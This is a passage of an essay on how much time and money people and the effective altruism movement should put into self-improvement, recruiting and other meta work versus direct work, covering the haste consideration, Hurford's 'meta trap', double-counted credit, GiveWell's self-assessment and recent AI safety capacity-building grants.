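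Others have argued for concentrating on the work itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, advises readers to spend most of their thought on the object level. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and recommends that people "cultivate an obsession" with it. The programmer Dan Luu, by contrast, argues that working on one's own speed is worthwhile.

A person can follow Yudkowsky's advice and Luu's at the same time. Someone who regularly spends 5% of their working time on improvement needs to become only 5.3% more productive in the remaining hours to get as much done as before. At 10% of their time, they need to become 11% more productive, and at 50%, twice as productive. Spending a small share of time on improvement is easy to justify, especially if the gains last, and it leaves most of the day for the work. Spending half would require the kind of result that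 D_Malik hoped for but could not point to.

Speed is also easier to measure than general wisdom, so people working on it are more likely to notice when they have stopped improving. A programmer can time the same kind of task before and after a change, much as the reader with acne could count spots. Being easier to measure doesn't make speed more important than judgement. Intel would not have saved its memory business by producing chips faster if the market itself was the problem.

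Raemon later tried to combine preparation and work in a single course, which he describes in the *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report*. Participants spend the second day on their long-term plans and write up at least two that seem compelling. On the third morning they do short exercises or puzzles that require planning, and that afternoon they begin real work on the best alternative to their current plan. They also predict how each exercise will go, so they can compare their predictions with the results.

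The afternoon of real work matters most here. By spending a few hours on a second-choice plan, a person can learn whether it deserves more time, and the work makes it easier to treat the plan as a serious option. Bob could also try one plan for an afternoon and then decide what he still needs to learn, without giving up his preparation.

LessWrong users have kept looking for ways to become more strategic. In January 2023, one responded to the title of Salamon's 2010 essay with a post called "Humans Can Be Manually Strategic". In May 2026, another published an "inner work" edition of the essay, applying her title to the work people do on their own minds.

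## Effective altruism's dispute over meta work

In effective altruism, meta work usually means getting other people to do or fund direct work, whereas someone who takes a typing class goes back to doing the typing themselves. One conversation can lead to a whole career of direct work, so the possible gain is much larger than from a class, but the recruiter has little control over what the recruit does next.

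### Recruiting early

Matt Wage made the boldest case for recruiting in *The haste consideration* (2012), written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He compares two worlds. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world as well as you can. In the second, you spend those two years persuading one person, who would otherwise have done nothing, to be at least as effective as you, and then you stop. The second world is at least as good as the first, so two years of recruiting are worth as much as all your later years of work.

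An obvious objection is that in the first world you might recruit ten people. Wage answers that your recruit in the second world is assumed to be at least as good at improving the world as you are, and so will do something at least as valuable. This reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. If every altruist could recruit an equal within two years, one altruist would become 8.6 billion in 66 years, which is more than the world's population. Recruits must become harder to find or less effective long before then.

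Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* argues that if a movement eventually saturates, starting two years earlier adds a few years to its life or makes it modestly larger, rather than doubling its final size.

Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey thought nobody in the movement still believed it. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, he put the movement's growth at more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year in 2018–2020. That slowdown lengthened the doubling time from under two years to more than seven. Carey also found that his own recruiting had become less productive. Close friends were the easiest to persuade, and the recruits who did the most good came from his high school and the local LessWrong group. By 2021 his direct work seemed to achieve more than further recruiting. He suggested that some students should spend about a month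 of full-time work on recruiting, and others a year.

Carey's other reason was that recruits don't change their minds when the recruiter does. A reader replied that this can be an argument for recruiting. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work, and you later discover a cause ten times better than your original one. If only a quarter of your recruits switch with you, you still gain half a year of work on the better cause, which achieves five times as much as a year of direct work on the original one. Carey accepted the point but still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because few recruits switch and recruiters become more fixed in their own views while persuading others.

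### Hurford's warning

By 2015, effective altruists had organisations that raised money for other charities. Several, including Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, claimed to raise many dollars for every dollar they received. Much of this money was for the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets.

Peter Hurford donated to such organisations and accepted the reasoning behind them, but he feared a "meta trap", in which a movement becomes very good at expanding and not necessarily at helping anyone. His example was a plan he had funded in some form. A donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, the mentors advise new university chapters, the chapters attract students, and the students graduate and give to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Hurford counted five steps between the donation and any benefit, and steps could fail.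 The mentors might do no better than one full-time adviser, or the chapters might produce few donors.

Hurford compared the plan's appeal to a famous error in judging probabilities. When psychologists described a politically active philosophy graduate named Linda, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Every step added to a plan likewise lowers the chance that the whole plan works. Hurford conceded that this doesn't make a long plan a bad bet, since the expected value can still rise. He also suspected that each new step adds more risk than leverage, which would count against long plans, but he had no figures to support this.

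An organiser of local effective altruism groups made a better version of the argument in 2016. People tend to overestimate what their own organisations achieve, and these errors multiply along a chain. If each of five links overstates its effect by 25%, the estimate for the whole chain is about three times the true value. Even a donor who doesn't mind risk should care about this, because it makes the estimate of expected value too high.

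As a student, Hurford had joked about starting a "Club Club", which would do nothing but recruit and retain its own members. The chapter plan would turn into this if chapters told students that the best thing they could do was build more chapters. The organiser wasn't worried, because a chain normally ends in a charity that does direct work, and that charity would have to change course drastically for the whole effort to achieve nothing. This argument is more reassuring for an organisation that raises money for bednets than for one that advises its recruits to recruit others.

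Hurford suspected that donors, himself included, also gave to meta organisations to avoid choosing between global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. But nobody can tell how much good a recruiter does without some view of what the recruits should work on. He recalled the saying, attributed to Abraham Lincoln, that someone with six hours to chop down a tree should spend the first four sharpening the axe. Someone who spends all six hours sharpening never cuts down the tree, and a movement doesn't know how many hours it has. This closely resembles Vance's warning about multiplying by zero. Neither Hurford nor his main critic, Benjamin Todd, mentions Vance, so the arguments are parallel.

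Hurford did not think the movement had fallen into the trap yet. He wanted plans to face more scrutiny the further they were from direct results, and he planned to split his own donations equally between meta projects and GiveWell's top charities. He also thought good direct work might be the best way to recruit people. GiveWell had spent little on marketing and credited its growth mostly to the quality of its research, which had attracted many donors and a large foundation.

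### How much was too much?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thought the real trap was doing too little indirect work. He guessed that people are biased against it because its effects are harder to see. Before the Scientific Revolution, most people did direct work such as growing food, and progress was slow. Since then, far more people have worked on improving how others do direct work, and progress has been rapid, although populists have always said that this wasn't real work. Schubert wrote that everyone agrees a movement must stop recruiting at some point, but that theLIVE question is the current balance between direct and indirect work, and he gave the haste consideration a lot of weight. Direct work helps recruiting because it is easy to explain, but he thought a few good examples would be enough.

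Schubert's history shows that indirect work can bring enormous benefits, though causation also ran the other way, since better harvests freed people to do research. A small movement can't work out from this history how much indirect work to do. Hurford agreed about the general bias but said that the effective altruists he met were far more excited about meta work than about GiveWell's charities.

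Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied the same year, estimating that the movement spent less than 5% of its resources on meta work. Hurford's equal split, applied to the whole movement, would therefore mean a tenfold increase. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%, which was less than Hurford proposed but still much more than the movement was spending. He said many meta organisations had decent evidence of having raised or redirected at least ten times what they spent. He was defending the kind of organisation he worked for, but he was right that a list of the dangers of meta work can't show that there is too much of it.

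A reader tested the 5% figure by adding up budgets. After some argument with Todd about what to count, the reader arrived at $3.2 million for meta organisations and $62 million for direct work, which puts meta work at about 5% of the total. Another $2.1 million could have gone in either category. But some of the direct money came from donors with no connection to the movement. Among people who answered the 2014 survey of effective altruists, about 20% of donations, by number rather than dollar value, went to meta organisations. Hurford and Todd may both have been right, since Hurford was describing enthusiasts and Todd was describing money.

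Todd and Hurford also meant different things by "meta". Todd included fundraising for particular charities and research into which causes matter most. Hurford was mainly worried about promoting effective altruism in general in the hope that recruits would later find something useful to do. Participants in the discussion of the organiser's 2016 post called the first kind "first-level meta" and the second "second-level meta". These correspond roughly to Vance's Levels 2 and 3.

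### Counting other people's good deeds

The organiser thought most meta organisations deserved more money, but expected donors to overpay for them eventually because of the way they report results. Giving What We Can claimed to have raised $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Both figures are averages, and an additional dollar may raise much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation spends $100,000 on a programme that raises $1 million and another $100,000 on one that raises $50,000. It can accurately report raising more than $5 for every dollar spent, but a new donor whose money goes to the second programme would raise only 50 cents per dollar.

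Several organisations may also claim credit for the same person's work. In the organiser's example, five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who then does $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done none of it without all five, each can correctly report a return of two to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good. These errors can also occur in first-level meta, since a charity's fundraisers can make them as easily as a movement's recruiters.

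A reader of the same post added a drawback that no ratio includes, which is that people doing meta work miss what they would learn from direct work, often about one field. The reader asked whether a movement would prefer to end up with members who had spent ten years recruiting, or with a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer.

Benjamin Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) compares the movement to a three-year-old whose parents gave her a sticker chart for good behaviour, and who covered it in stickers herself. GiveWell, he says, tracked its own impact by website visits and money moved, which measure how much people trust it rather than how many lives it saves. It had estimated that VillageReach, which worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and donors gave the charity over $2 million on its recommendation. GiveWell later told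 Hoffman that it had found reasons to doubt its conclusion, but its impact page still counted the money. The Against Malaria Foundation had collected data on malaria cases where it gave out nets, but considered the data too unreliable to show trends, and GiveWell stopped following the data.

This weakens Hurford's best example. If GiveWell's research attracts many donors, that shows they find the research convincing, but it doesn't show that malaria rates have fallen.

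Hoffman thought the movement was now using this trust to win support for new ventures. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, funded more speculative projects and in 2017 granted OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain a seat on its board. The Centre for Effective Altruism then invited the public to delegate donations to four new funds, all run by staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Hoffman likened this to a confidence game, in which early trust is the reason for more trust. He wanted organisations to keep a narrow scope and ask for trust separately for each venture.

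The comparison is too harsh on GiveWell. A Ponzi scheme has no real investments, whereas donors' money bought real nets, and randomised trials had tested whether similar programmes work. Hoffman himself says GiveWell did unusually well for a major funder. His complaint is stronger against speculative grants and recruiting, where no trial supports the estimate and the amount of money moved may be the only number available.

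In Vance's chain, benefits pass down from mathematics to engineering to daily work. The Values-to-Actions Decision Chain, the 2018 model by Remmelt Ellen that links to Vance, adds that news of results has to travel back up, or the people who set priorities will go on using outdated assumptions. Ellen thought a team of 24 at a large funder could not gather and process as much detail as a thousand committed people exchanging information, and he wanted more small local experiments. A commenter, Gregory Lewis, doubted that this would change priorities radically and warned that many keen but inexperienced people might add "heat rather than light". Ellen later called his own writing from that time useful but cocky. Even so, the feedback requirement is a real addition to Vance's chain, and VillageReach shows why it matters.

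### What funders spend now

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, directed more than $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. For comparison, donors gave about $9 million to all AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Asya Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's separate capacity-building team, which tries to get more people working on global catastrophic risks and now concentrates on AI. She writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

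That is about 15% of Coefficient's total, within the range Todd recommended. When compared with spending on technical AI safety alone, the amount is close to Hurford's equal split. As in 2015, the answer depends on what one counts as the movement. The 15% also leaves out some meta work, such as Coefficient's fund for effective giving and careers. Second-level meta work still receives funding too. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has given more than $400 million, partly to projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

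The careers side of the giving and careers fund held its first open call in 2026. Coefficient Giving received 474 applications and awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations, well above the $5 million or so it had expected to spend. It modelled each grant's social return on investment. On the giving side, organisations in the fund's portfolio moved about $300 million in donations in 2025. Hoffman objected to this kind of measure, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the donors would have given anyway. The fund plans to commission research to estimate that amount better.

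Direct work still receives large sums. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that Coefficient approved over $400 million in 2025 to improve the lives of people and farm animals. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The two totals may overlap because Coefficient funds GiveWell's recommendations.

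Coefficient's billion-dollar commitment is partly capacity building. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient explains that it expects much more money from other donors in the coming years and wants charities to grow in time to use it. It admits that the amount depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy, and the share of that which goes to global health. Hurford worried about chains of dependencies like this one, but if the new donors never appear, the charities will still have helped people with the first billion.

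The same announcement offers $200,000 to $10 million to people who want to develop a plan for a new fund. The benefit of that money depends much more on the rest of the chain, since a plan helps nobody unless someone carries it out.

### Recruiting when time may be short

Bergal's basic argument for capacity building resembles Wage's. You can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their career. Which is better depends on how easily you can persuade people, and she has some evidence on this. In 2023, her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked without prompting for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%.

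Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, that respondents knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also covers only people who entered or approached the field, so it can't show how many others attended the same groups and did something else. And since each person could name four influences, several programmes could get credit for the same career, as with Alice.

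MATS, which trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, has a more impressive record. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a side project for some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so some alumni would surely have entered the field without it. In late 2025, MATS Research also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they need.

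Bergal concludes that many of the people whom large AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding capacity-building organisations or joining them early. She has no rigorous way to compare the two options and relies on her own judgement and that of colleagues. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people who could do capacity building should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many could. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought people doing direct work should spend more of their time helping with capacity building, so that they wouldn't have to choose only one.

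If AI can soon do the research, new recruits may arrive too late. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expected very powerful AI in 2028, guessed that about half of those starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thought the objection had some force against programmes for high-school students. Others pointed out that it applies much less to policy and communication.

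Both positions are compatible with a simple calculation. Suppose it takes three months of your time to recruit someone, who then needs a year of training before working as well as you. If only two years remain in which human work matters, a successful recruit contributes nine months of work, so recruiting beats direct work if it succeeds more than a third of the time. With ten years left, a success rate of 3% is enough. Short timelines therefore make recruiting much harder to justify, but they don't rule it out, and they strengthen the case for recruiting people who need little training.

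Money may become less of a constraint. One commenter expected people at Anthropic, the AI company, to donate so much that the field would run short of good projects and people to fund. But a larger workforce helps only if it does the right work, and some recruits go on to make AI more powerful. Commenters disagreed about how many MATS alumni do this. One estimated three for every hundred who work in safety, and another estimated one for every eight. Even the higher figure might be acceptable if safety work is much more neglected, though it doesn't measure how much each person speeds up or slows down the danger.

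The most serious charge against capacity building is that it helped produce DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter argued that all three grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that if those efforts are blamed for the companies, capacity building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with AI risk, without which the world would face the same dangers but be less prepared.

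Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar defence but thought the total combined some capacity building that is predictably very good with some that is predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power, or to places that reward helping others to understand accurately what is happening.
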